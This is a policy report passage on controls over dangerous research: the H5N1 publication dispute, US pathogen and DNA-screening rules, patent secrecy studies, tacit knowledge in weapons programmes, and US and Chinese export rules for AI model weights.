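The journals acted first. In the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003), the editors of *Nature*, *PNAS* and other journals accepted that a paper might occasionally do more harm than good. In such cases, they said, the authors should modify the paper or the journal should not publish it. More than 20 publishers of leading journals joined, and some observers saw the move as an attempt to prevent stricter government rules, Hagmann reported in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*.

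The editors also insisted that papers contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. It is hard to keep both promises for a dangerous result, because an attacker needs much the same detail as a scientist checking it. The signatories acknowledged that results spread through seminars, meetings and web postings, which editors do not control.

The National Academies' 2004 report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, by a committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, described seven kinds of experiment that scientists should submit for review before starting, but left decisions about publication to authors and journals. It also called for a national board of scientists and security experts to advise the government. The government set up such a board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the same year. The board could recommend that a journal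 remove parts of a paper or reject it, but the journal was free to ignore the recommendation.

### Two papers on bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had done similar work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

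NSABB's members debated the papers for five and a half weeks, in hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On 21 November they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details of the methods and data. They were worried about terrorists and accidents. *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports that the board feared the details would draw more laboratories into the field and make an accidental release more likely.

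Health officials had a different worry, that the new research could undermine a framework countries had agreed on earlier that year for sharing flu viruses and the vaccines made from them. The World Health Organization (WHO) gave this warning on 30 December, according to the National Academies' *Official Statements*. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced that they would pause such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

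At a WHO meeting in February, the two teams presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. They then revised their papers, and the US government asked NSABB to review them again. After two days of closed meetings, including a classified briefing, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once he had made some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasoning of both sides.

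The government accepted the advice on 20 April, Akst reported in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, according to *Flu Researcher Ron Fouchier Loses Legal Fight Over H5N1 Studies* (2013). Five months passed between the request for redaction and the government's change of mind, though the papers would have spent some of that time in ordinary review.

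### Why redaction failed

The plan depended on giving the missing details to people who needed them, such as health officials watching for dangerous mutations in countries where H5N1 was common, but nobody had a way to do this. In March, NSABB called for a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who had a legitimate need, and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Classification, the tool named in NSDD-189, would have shut out most foreign health officials. The board also feared that other countries would think the United States was holding back information they needed, and would cooperate less on flu.

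The developer of a hosted AI model is better placed, because it can limit access to approved users.

The case for secrecy had also weakened. After reading the revised papers, the majority concluded that they did not contain enough information to enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence about the virus in nature suggested that knowing the mutations might help with surveillance. The most important finding, that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, had been public since the Malta conference. NSABB had never proposed to hide that finding, although it would encourage anyone trying to repeat the work.

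The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted its immediate value to public health, because viruses in nature might evolve differently and existing surveillance could not detect a dangerous strain in real time. The two sides had read the same revised papers but disagreed about whether the altered virus was still highly lethal. No attack followed publication, but this doesn't show which side was right, because an attacker would also have needed tacit knowledge and the right materials.

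### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had no power to block a scientific paper directly. Officials saw an export licence as the only instrument available, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. European Union rules require a licence to send some sensitive technology outside the EU, but exempt fundamental research. CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported that the Dutch health minister told parliament on 7 March 2012 that Fouchier needed a licence to share the details outside the EU.

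Fouchier at first planned to publish without an export licence. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April, a week after the US government cleared the paper. The requirement therefore probably added little to the delay, but the Dutch government had established that it could demand a licence.

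Erasmus challenged that demand in court. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government, citing the 2004 UN resolution on export controls. In mid-2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds, reasoning that Erasmus had nothing to contest because Fouchier had applied for the licence and received it. The appeals court did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government had been entitled to require a licence.

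The Dutch government saw the outcome as a vindication. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher interviewed in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), said the common view was that scientists still had to apply for an export licence. Anyone who wanted a court to decide whether a licence was required would have to sue before applying or after being refused.

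Fouchier's descriptions of his own work show why the exemption is hard to apply. He told the Dutch authorities that it was fundamental research, but elsewhere he said it was meant to help prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Online journals caused another problem. In principle, a Dutch scientist could publish in a Dutch journal without a licence, but people in other countries can read a journal's website within minutes. American export rules mostly avoid this problem by excluding published information.

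The case also exposed the limits of voluntary codes. A Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity had existed since 2007, and Fouchier, who had sat on its advisory board, believed his experiments complied with it. Van der Bruggen believes such a code can make scientists think about the risks but cannot settle whether they should do a particular experiment.

### From manuscripts to grants

NSABB concluded that officials should identify risky work early, not when a manuscript is ready for a journal. The US government had issued a policy to that effect in 2012, the day before the board reversed itself. It told agencies to review the research they funded on a list of dangerous agents, and a 2014 policy required universities to do much of the reviewing. In October 2014 the government also stopped funding some experiments that could make flu and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It ended this pause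 in December 2017, when the health department issued rules for deciding which of these experiments to fund. Klotz and Koblentz, two biosecurity analysts, found the rules' principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process.

In May 2024 the White House replaced these policies with a broader one, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new policy would send more studies to special review but was narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

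The policy was about to take effect when President Trump issued an executive order on 5 May 2025 calling for its replacement. Two days later, NIH said in its *Implementation Update* that it would stop accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a biological agent more harmful in certain ways.

The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed on 20 July 2026. It drops the list of agents. Instead it bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, if this could seriously harm society. It also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. A project that only might produce such an outcome can still get funding, by these steps:

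1. Before applying, the scientist judges whether the project falls under the policy and signs a statement to that effect.
2. If it might, the scientist and a university panel of at least five experts weigh its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency wants to fund the project, they write a fuller assessment and a plan to change the experiments so that they stay within the rules.
4. A single national review body, made up of officials and outside experts, makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
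5. The agency decides, and the plan becomes a condition of the grant. If the work produces a banned result anyway, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

The last step deals with a weakness of early review, which is that no reviewer can foresee every result. Fouchier had complied with the safety rules of several authorities, and his laboratory had upgraded its containment for the project, but he was surprised when the experiment worked. But the penalty for not recognising a banned result is loss of funding and up to five years without federal life sciences money, so a cautious scientist may prefer to avoid the field.

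Critics say this is already happening. 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026, in Chinese) that NIH and other agencies had paused 40 projects since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the microbiology society ASM said the bans would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Even Lipsitch thought agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

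ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness office, defends the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. The policy's wording gives critics some support, because banned research and research that needs review involve the same seven outcomes and differ mainly in how likely someone judges those outcomes to be. Two honest reviewers could therefore put the same experiment in different categories.

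ASPR also says the policy is not meant to stop scientists from publishing. It only invites journals to consider stricter review of risky manuscripts. But the plan attached to a grant can include limits on sharing information, so an agency could restrict what a scientist reports. Such a restriction would be hard to reconcile with NSDD-189 unless a statute allowed it. An agency could refuse to fund the work without raising that conflict.

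The bans do not cover private laboratories, and the government says it would need new legislation to include them. The bans also exempt purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The White House will instead have a group of agencies monitor the use of AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). A university could therefore use a federal grant to train a model that designs dangerous agents, but not to make the agents.

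By late November NIH had not issued its own guidance on the policy, and the flagged projects were still on hold, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026). One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180.

### Pathogens and made-to-order DNA

Other rules apply to the physical materials, whoever pays for the research. A 1996 law tightened the rules for laboratories that ship or receive "select agents", which are listed microbes and toxins that could cause serious harm. After the anthrax letters, Congress extended the controls to possession, requiring laboratories to register and staff to undergo background checks. These rules have legal force, unlike NSABB's advice. Officials periodically inspected laboratories that did the H5N1 experiments, but the inspections gave them no say over what the scientists published.

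Restricting access to a list of agents works less well if someone can make a listed agent from scratch. In 2002 scientists announced that they had synthesised poliovirus, and companies that make DNA to order began to look for ways to prevent misuse. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private firms had developed software to check orders for dangerous sequences by the middle of the decade. DNA companies used it voluntarily. In 2024 the White House told scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders.

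That framework relied largely on suppliers to confirm their own compliance. A new policy, issued on 5 November 2026, requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology to verify the screening software and test it with simulated attacks. Suppliers must also check who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. For NIH grantees, the purchasing rules start in July 2027 for DNA and October 2027 for the machines.

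The new policy still applies only to buyers with federal money. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut firms that screen. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* therefore urges Congress to require screening by every supplier, and bills are pending in both houses. Leading American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June supporting such a law, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

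Unlike the attempt to redact the H5N1 papers, screening lets a supplier refuse a suspicious customer without withholding anything from other scientists. It can also stop someone who has already read the published method. But it works only when there is a physical order to inspect, and an attacker can get around it by finding one supplier that doesn't screen.

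## Which controls on research actually slowed diffusion?

Nobody has measured how many attackers DNA screening has turned away, and similar data are missing for most other controls. Dates and documents still allow a rough comparison. A control's effect is only the time it added, not the whole time a country or company took to acquire the restricted item.

| Target | Tool | Route left open | Delay the control probably added | Evidence |
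|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite measurement, 1940 | Voluntary restraint | Germany's own experiments | German reactor project: a year at most | Weak, because Germany also lacked clean coke |
| Fission bomb design | Classification | Spying, independent design | States making their own fissile material: perhaps none. Small groups: unknown | Moderate for states, almost none for groups |
| Fissile material | Supplier rules, inspection | Home production | States with little industry: years, possibly decades | Good that material set the pace, weaker on how much the controls contributed |
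| Centrifuge design | Soviet secrecy, then Western classification | Returning prisoners, published reports, theft | Other countries: about 3 to 7 years from 1953. Little after 1960 | Moderate |
| University research, 1980s | Visa refusals, export rules | Spying, smuggling, legal trade | Soviet Union: unknown | Weak |
| Know-how in American laboratories | Deemed-export licences | Published and fundamental research, jobs elsewhere | Foreign staff: weeks to months. Their home countries: unknown | Good for staff, very weak for countries |
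| Cryptography papers | Threats, secrecy orders, voluntary review | Journals, conferences, post | Almost nobody | Good |
| Encryption products | Export licences | Foreign products, free software | Ordinary customers: several years. Determined users: almost none | Moderate |
| Bird flu papers | Request to redact, Dutch export licence | Conference talks, then full publication | Readers: up to five months | Good on dates, none on attackers |
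| Dangerous DNA sequences | Screening of orders | Suppliers that do not screen | Unknown | None yet |
| Patent applications, 1940 to 1945 | Secrecy orders | Spying, independent invention | Other inventors: about 2.5 years for early applications, up to 5 | The best available |

The patent evidence is the best because economists could compare thousands of secret inventions with similar open ones.

### What happens to a secret patent

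A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for a public description that lets a skilled person reproduce the invention. A secrecy order suspends both the exclusive rights and the public description. Congress revived these orders in July 1940, and the US Patent Office imposed about 11,200 during the war, on roughly one application in 25. The Office lifted nearly all of them at once in November 1945.

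Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that sudden release to study the effects of secrecy. Gross traced 8,475 of the secret applications through government archives and found that 6,353 had become patents by 1979. The study mainly compared these with other patents from the same year and technical class. As a check, it also used 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. It excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945.

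Officials had chosen important inventions to keep secret, so comparing secret patents directly with others would be misleading. Later patents cited the secret ones more than 1.5 times as often as they cited typical patents of the same class and year. Gross therefore compared secret patents by how long they were hidden. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from the spring of 1945 could stay secret for only a few months.

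Among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for how open patents fared in the same years. This pattern did not appear among patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, or among the secret patents of government research contractors, who could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and the gap then closed. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on work for a few years, but not permanently.

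To measure commercial use, Gross searched five editions of the chemical company Du Pont's product catalogue, from 1938 to 1955–56, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. The search covered only one company, and rivals may have sold substitutes in the meantime.

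Companies with a high share of secret patent applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was concentrated among small companies and those without government contracts. Some that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead.

The secrecy orders appear to have kept technology out of print. Gross tracked new words from patent titles in other patents and in Google's scanned books. Words from secret patents were no more common than words from open ones until 1945, when their use jumped. Other wartime security rules probably also helped keep these words out of print before then. A count of printed words also cannot show what foreign spies had already obtained.

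### Secrecy orders in peacetime

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allowed the government to impose secrecy orders in peacetime for a year at a time, with no limit on renewals. *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2020) identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders were later lifted. Those orders lasted 4.1 years on average.

Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so the three economists studied citations to the earlier patents on which the secret ones had built. If a secret patent improves an antenna described in an open patent, other inventors cannot build on the improvement, so fewer of them should produce inventions that cite the original antenna. The economists matched these earlier patents with others from the same field and year that had received the same number of citations before the secrecy order began.

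When a secrecy order lasted more than three years, the earlier patents received about 1.35 fewer citations during the secrecy than their matches did, a fall of 41 percent against an average of 3.3. The overall estimates ranged from 30 to 50 percent. Inventions by US government agencies were an exception, and the fall was concentrated among inventors far away. The journal version, *Do patents enable disclosure?* (2024), reports that the shortfall continued after the orders ended.

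These effects are large, but they include lost inventions of every kind. A radar improvement that was never made might have come from a hostile state's laboratory or from an American company that would have sold it to the US Navy.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force in September 2024. Officials had imposed 356 in the preceding year, up from 125 the year before. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, puts the total at 6,543 in 2025. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, calculates that private inventors received an average of only 15 new orders a year over five years, so most orders cover people who work for the government or under contract to it and already expect some secrecy. Orders also cannot retrieve what an inventor has already published, and Nestor adds that a patent reform which took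 effect in 2013 gave inventors more freedom to disclose an invention before they apply.

### Skills that nobody can write down

A patent is supposed to contain everything a skilled reader needs, but weapons programmes also depend on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and contact. If tacit knowledge matters, a team with a complete set of documents will still have to rediscover much of how to do the job. Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* includes a study, written with Graham Spinardi, that looks for this effect in nuclear weapons development.

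In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, later director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of a bomb. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Much of the extra work was practical, such as casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles. Experience was still scarce in the 1980s, when weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer took five years to become useful. One designer had tried to explain the craft in a classified textbook but gave up.

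Attempts to copy a bomb give a more direct test. The original Nagasaki bomb took three years to build. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the design from Klaus Fuchs and took four years to build a version of it. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos and wrote down what they remembered, but it took five years and had to change the design. Its engineers filled gaps between the explosive blocks with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master compressing the core with explosives.

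Most of these countries were also building plants to make plutonium or enriched uranium, so MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how much of the time skill alone accounts for. The closest thing to a test of skill alone is Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952 with access to American fissile material and Los Alamos's data. Its first three tests disappointed, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had chosen unproven designs, which may explain the failures just as well as inexperience.

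Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and found similar difficulties in biological weapons programmes. Her book, *Barriers to bioweapons*, concludes that such programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent. Scientists adjust a laboratory procedure as they use it and seldom record the changes, so a team that obtains the written version gets only part of the method. Poor management and secrecy make this worse. In a 2012 article, also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, she argues that hidden programmes suffer most because their staff cannot learn freely from others. She finds the same limits in small programmes, such as those of South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo.

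One objection is that determined states rebuilt the skill. The Soviet Union, France and China all tested bombs without extensive help from anyone who had designed one before. The Soviet biological weapons programme was rigid and wasteful, and some of its staff faked results, yet it produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, according to a press report quoted by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*.

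MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that reinvention takes time and money, not that tacit knowledge stops such states. China needed about nine years and several hundred thousand people, including peasants trained to look for uranium. Britain had more than 1,000 non-industrial staff on weapons work alone. A government can decide to commit those resources, but a small group usually cannot, so their argument is much stronger for groups than for states.

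The need for skill also becomes a weaker barrier as machines take over skilled work. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras that earlier programmes had to build. Its programme still struggled with fear and bad management, as Eden notes in discussing a book on Iraq and Libya. Eden also asks whether gene editing and automated DNA construction will reduce the skill that biology demands, but leaves the question open. In a 2024 George Mason University podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that new tools, including AI, do not remove the barrier because they require new expertise, though AI systems have become far more capable since then.

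Governments did not create this barrier and cannot create one by decree. They can only avoid giving the skill away, for example by limiting long visits to sensitive laboratories, as the Corson panel suggested.

### Four explanations for the delays

Controls delayed nuclear programmes the longest because those programmes needed a scarce physical input. The same explanation fits cryptography, which controls failed to contain, since running a cipher requires no rare material. It does not fit the wartime patents, whose later use depended on how long they had been kept secret. Scarcity can also ease over time, as the spread of basic centrifuges showed.

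The tacit-knowledge explanation fits bombs, biological weapons and the Soviet factories that struggled to make what their scientists had read about. It also fits cryptography, which needed little tacit knowledge because a competent programmer could turn a published method into a working program. It fits centrifuges less well. If Kemp is right about how quickly small teams built prototypes, lack of skill did not hold back a serious programme for long. Hydrogen bombs are also hard to explain this way, because four countries followed the United States from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them did it faster than it had.

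Some secrets lasted because few people held them. The Soviet centrifuge stayed secret while everyone who understood it was still in the Soviet Union, and only the inventor, an employer and some officials had to keep quiet about a wartime patent application. But small numbers help only if the holders want to keep the secret and nobody else can learn it another way. Only two teams had the bird flu results, but both wanted to publish. Strict limits on access to American centrifuge work did little to slow the spread of the technology abroad because Zippe's reports were already in print.

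Agreement among all capable suppliers worked best for enriched uranium, when only the major nuclear powers could sell it. In other cases, one missing party was enough to undo a control. Joliot's team would not join the physicists' 1939 pact, foreign companies sold encryption that American ones could not export, and a European manufacturer offered satellites without American parts. Suppliers can agree most easily when there are few of them, which is usually because something is scarce. The historical cases therefore cannot show how much agreement achieves without scarcity.

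Strong encryption reached ordinary products late because exporters obeyed the law and customers did not care enough to look elsewhere. None of the four explains this delay.

### Why success is hard to see

A list of famous leaks makes secrecy look less effective than it was, because historians mostly study secrets that leaked or that governments released. Two of the wartime patent applications, both on cryptography, stayed secret until 2000, so anyone assessing the programme in 1990 would have missed them. De Rassenfosse and colleagues could study only secrecy orders that officials had lifted, and the thousands still in force may protect the best-kept secrets.

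Governments' choice of what to control also distorts the comparison, and can make controls look either less or more effective than they were. Governments tend to control important technologies, which many people are trying to obtain. If Gross had simply compared citations, secrecy would have appeared to encourage later invention. Governments also control unusually difficult technologies, such as nuclear weapons. These would have spread slowly under any rules, so controls can appear to have slowed them more than they did.

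The best way around this problem is to study abrupt changes in the rules, because the technology is the same before and after. Two such changes were the release of the wartime patents and the publication of Zippe's reports. Neither shows the effect of the rules alone. The end of the war also changed much else in American industry, and some countries may have started centrifuge programmes because they wanted nuclear power. The 1994 change to the deemed-export rule might have been a third case, but too little information about it survives.

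### Criteria for judging a new control

The cases suggest seven things to establish about any proposed control, before it starts if possible.

1. **The routes it leaves open.** A control is worth little if its targets already prefer another route, as Soviet collectors did when American officials were policing conferences.
2. **The holders and their motives.** Secrecy is most likely to last when a few organisations hold the information and each has its own reasons to keep it. It is least likely to last when the holders build their careers on publishing.
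3. **What else a recipient needs.** If a copy is useless without rare material, special equipment or years of practice, a leak does less damage and the government has another chance to intervene.
4. **Other suppliers.** The control has to include everyone who can supply the same thing or a good substitute. Otherwise, the delay lasts only until the buyer finds the supplier that stayed out.
5. **The delay for each kind of actor.** A rival state, a company and a small group need separate estimates, each measured against what that actor would have done without the control. The estimate should also cover how long any scarcity will last.
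6. **The cost to everyone else.** This includes inventions that never appear, staff who take jobs abroad and products that ship with weak security. Those losses are easy to overlook because the people who bear them may never learn what they missed.
7. **A way to detect failure.** An agency should record refusals, breaches and withdrawn work from the first day, and set a date to review them.

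## What rules have governments written for model weights?

The two main attempts to write general export rules for model weights are recent and almost untested. The US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025 and never enforced it. China's Ministry of Commerce published draft rules in October 2026 and had not finalised them by early December. There is no record of refusals or leaks under either set of rules, so any judgement has to start from their wording.

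### An open question in 2024

In October 2023, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, to study the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models. NTIA published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. It assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger that published weights add beyond that posed by existing tools such as hosted models, search engines and textbooks. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

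Six months later, the Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of the strongest closed models. It exempted open-weight models, citing this report.

### What the rule counted

The rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Department's control list. The entry covered "parameters", meaning any values a model learns in training, if the training took 10²⁶ operations or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the amount of computing as a proxy for capability because the two tend to rise together, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It chose not to set the threshold lower because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers.

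The entry's notes explain how to count operations. For each piece of training data, a simple model with *N* weights performs about 2*N* operations to produce an output and 4*N* more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training on *D* pieces of data therefore takes about 6*ND* operations. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion pieces of text, would need 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. But many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each piece. If this model used 50 billion, training would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of the threshold.

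Another note dealt with distillation. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data too. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a team spends 3 × 10²⁵ operations training a model, mostly on unpublished answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ to train. The new model counts as at least 2.3 × 10²⁶ and falls under the control.

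This was a sensible way to stop a cheap imitation from escaping a rule based on cost, but it would have been hard to enforce because officials would have had to learn where a developer's training data came from. The note also covered only unpublished data, so a team that first posted the answers online might have avoided it.

The entry excluded some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The test compared the operations used to train a closed model with the number a developer would need, using the best published methods, to match the most capable published model on widely used benchmarks. If the closed model had used fewer, it was not controlled. The bureau reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert a closed model when a stronger one was free to download. Exporters could apply the test themselves, using government guidance, or ask the bureau for a ruling.

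The real threshold could therefore rise above 10²⁶, depending on what other developers published. A strong open-weight release from a Chinese company could have exempted several American closed models from the control.

### Who needed a licence

The licence requirement applied to every destination, but an exception removed it for most transfers among allies. Companies headquartered in the United States or any of 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could receive controlled weights without a licence in any country except Macau and those under an American arms embargo, such as China.

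In return, the company had to store the weights securely. The conditions in AGORA's copy of the rule include keeping them on devices that no other organisation used and having an approved outside assessor check the data centre's security every year. The operator also had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

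Applications to send weights to companies headquartered anywhere else faced a presumption of denial. The bureau said a single diversion could do extreme damage, because a terrorist group that obtained the weights might gain permanent access to all the model's capabilities.

The rule also covered weights that foreign developers trained with controlled chips or servers. Those weights were subject to American export rules wherever they went. The bureau reasoned that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. The weights stayed controlled even if someone later fine-tuned the model on other hardware.

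The rule was fairly lenient on deemed exports. Its introductory explanation exempts people employed by companies headquartered in the United States or a listed partner. The regulation itself is slightly narrower, exempting only those companies' "permanent regular employees". A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at an American AI company could therefore have worked on the weights in California without a licence. A visiting researcher, or a foreign engineer in an Indian company's California office, might have needed one. The 2022 chip controls had been lenient in the same way, but the department was stricter in a June 2026 letter to Anthropic about two of the company's models.

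### Three imaginary models

Suppose that the most capable published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and that nobody could have matched it with fewer.

| Model | Does 4E091 cover it? | Transfers that need a licence | Transfers that need none |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** An American company trains a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Selling a copy to a Brazilian bank | Storing a copy in the company's own secure data centre in Brazil; letting the bank use the hosted model |
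| **B.** An Indian company trains a closed model in India with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations on controlled chips | Yes, because of the chips | Sending a copy to a Singaporean company, or to another company in India | Sending a copy to a German company's secure data centre in Germany |
| **C.** An American start-up adapts the best published model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ further operations and keeps the result private | No | None under this entry | Any transfer that other export rules allow |

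The Brazilian bank could use all of Model A's capabilities, but it could not hold the model's weights. The rule's main purpose was to let customers around the world use the strongest models through an interface while the weights stayed with companies the bureau trusted.

The Indian company would have needed American permission to give its own model to a neighbour. Its legal position could also have changed suddenly if someone published a model that took at least 2 × 10²⁶ operations to match. The control would then still have covered Model A but no longer Model B.

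Model C used 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations in total, which is over the threshold. It was exempt because the entry allowed a developer to add up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to a published model, or 25 percent if that was higher. The introductory explanation gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, a discrepancy that could have mattered to a start-up near the limit.

### Why published weights stayed out

The exclusion for published material already kept open-weight models outside the rule, but the bureau also gave policy reasons for leaving them out. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the best ones were weaker than the best closed models. Published weights also allowed small research groups to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies to build products that the leading developers had neglected, such as translation software.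 Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for risks.

The bureau concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and said the government would keep watching. Its first two reasons would weaken as open-weight models improved, and officials would then have to weigh the same benefits against greater risks.

The Biden administration tolerated open weights while it collected evidence. In July 2025 the Trump administration gave them firmer support. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, and that the United States needed leading open models of its own. It left the decision to publish to developers and recommended helping start-ups and academics get computing power. The plan also treated open models as an advantage in competition with other countries. Its support made a future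 restriction politically harder but did not change the law.

### A rule that nobody enforced

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. The bureau's head told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a law firm summary. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. These objections were mainly about the rule's limits on chip exports, which affected far more buyers than its control on weights did.

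The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published on 19 November that mainly restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. The new rule confirms that the bureau had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

The rule therefore provides no evidence on whether a licence requirement would have slowed the spread of weights. The bureau hoped for a "staged" spread, in which officials could study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread widely. For chips, it set the limits on approved foreign data centre operators so that each would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the largest training clusters. It gave no comparable figure for weights. The closed-model exclusion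 would have ended the control on a model as soon as developers published an open model that was as good, so the delay could not have lasted longer than the lead of closed models over open ones.

### China's draft catalogue

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so a Chinese restriction could affect far more users than the American rule would have. In June 2026, Chinese officials began closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, both open and closed, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which involved companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

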